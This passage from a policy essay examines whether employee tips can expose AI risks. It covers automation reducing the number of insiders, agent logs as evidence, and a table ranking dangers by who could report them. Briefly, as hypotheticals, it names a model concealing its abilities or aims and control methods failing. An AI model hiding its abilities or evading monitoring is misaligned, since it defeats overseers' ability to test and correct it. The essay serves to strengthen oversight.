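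Disagreement among specialists is still worth reporting. If a company tells a regulator that its model is safe to use and half of its safety team disagrees, the regulator should know, even if it cannot tell which half is right. It can ask for both arguments in writing and give them to outside experts. It should not assume that the first employee who calls speaks for everyone at the company.

### Fewer people to notice

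The number of people who could report may also be falling, because AI now does much of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised that work and could still report what they saw, but they see less when they set a goal and read a summary than when they run the experiment themselves.

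Automation could also make wrongdoing easier to hide. In the earlier example, cutting the number of insiders from 20 to five greatly lowered the chance of discovery, but a scheme that needed 20 specialists might not have worked with five. If agents can do the specialists' work, the only people a company may need to persuade to keep quiet are the few who instruct the agents.

Using agents could make reporting easier in one respect, though, because they leave detailed logs of what they did, and a log is better evidence than a colleague's memory of a meeting. A single employee who knew where the logs were could point an investigator to a complete record. This would only work if the company kept the logs and the investigator had the power to demand them and some way to read millions of lines.

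Korbak and colleagues warn that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor, and that the industry does not yet know how to develop models safely if it cannot monitor them. This is a reason for caution about relying on such records, since a log can show every command an agent ran without showing why it ran them.

### Which dangers a tip could reveal

AI dangers therefore differ in how much an insider could reveal about them. The table orders them from dangers that a single employee could expose to dangers that no one inside a company yet understands.

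| Danger | Who inside would know | What a tip could supply | What the supervisor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hides an incident | Security staff, lawyers, executives | The date, the victim and the location of the logs | Power to demand the logs |
| The company skips a test it promised to run | The testing team | The name of the test and the missed deadline | Very little technical knowledge |
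| The company withholds a bad test result | The testers and their managers | The result itself | Someone who can say how bad it is |
| Nobody monitors a risky experiment properly | Security staff and some researchers | A description of what nobody is checking | Specialists who can inspect quickly |
| A safety test is too easy | Some specialists, who may disagree | An argument and perhaps a harder test | Its own experts, or independent ones |
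| An agent causes harm that nobody at the company notices | No one | Nothing | Reports from victims and outside monitoring |
| A model conceals its abilities or aims | No one with confidence | Suspicions and odd results | Better methods for testing models |
| Methods of control fail on a more capable future model | No one | Conflicting forecasts | Research that nobody has yet done |

In the first two rows, an ordinary enforcement agency could make good use of a tip. In the third to fifth rows, a tip is useful only to an agency that can judge it or quickly find someone who can. In the last three rows, no employee has the missing knowledge, so rewards and protection cannot bring it out.

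A danger that employees cannot report now can become reportable. If researchers devise a reliable test for hidden abilities, a company might withhold the result when its model fails, and an employee might report it. Even before then, employees can report that their company does not know something it claims to know. Suppose a developer assures a regulator that its model cannot hide its abilities during testing, and a tester knows that the company has no method for checking this. The tester cannot say whether the model is dangerous, but can report that the company has no basis for its assurance, and the regulator can ask the company to show its method.
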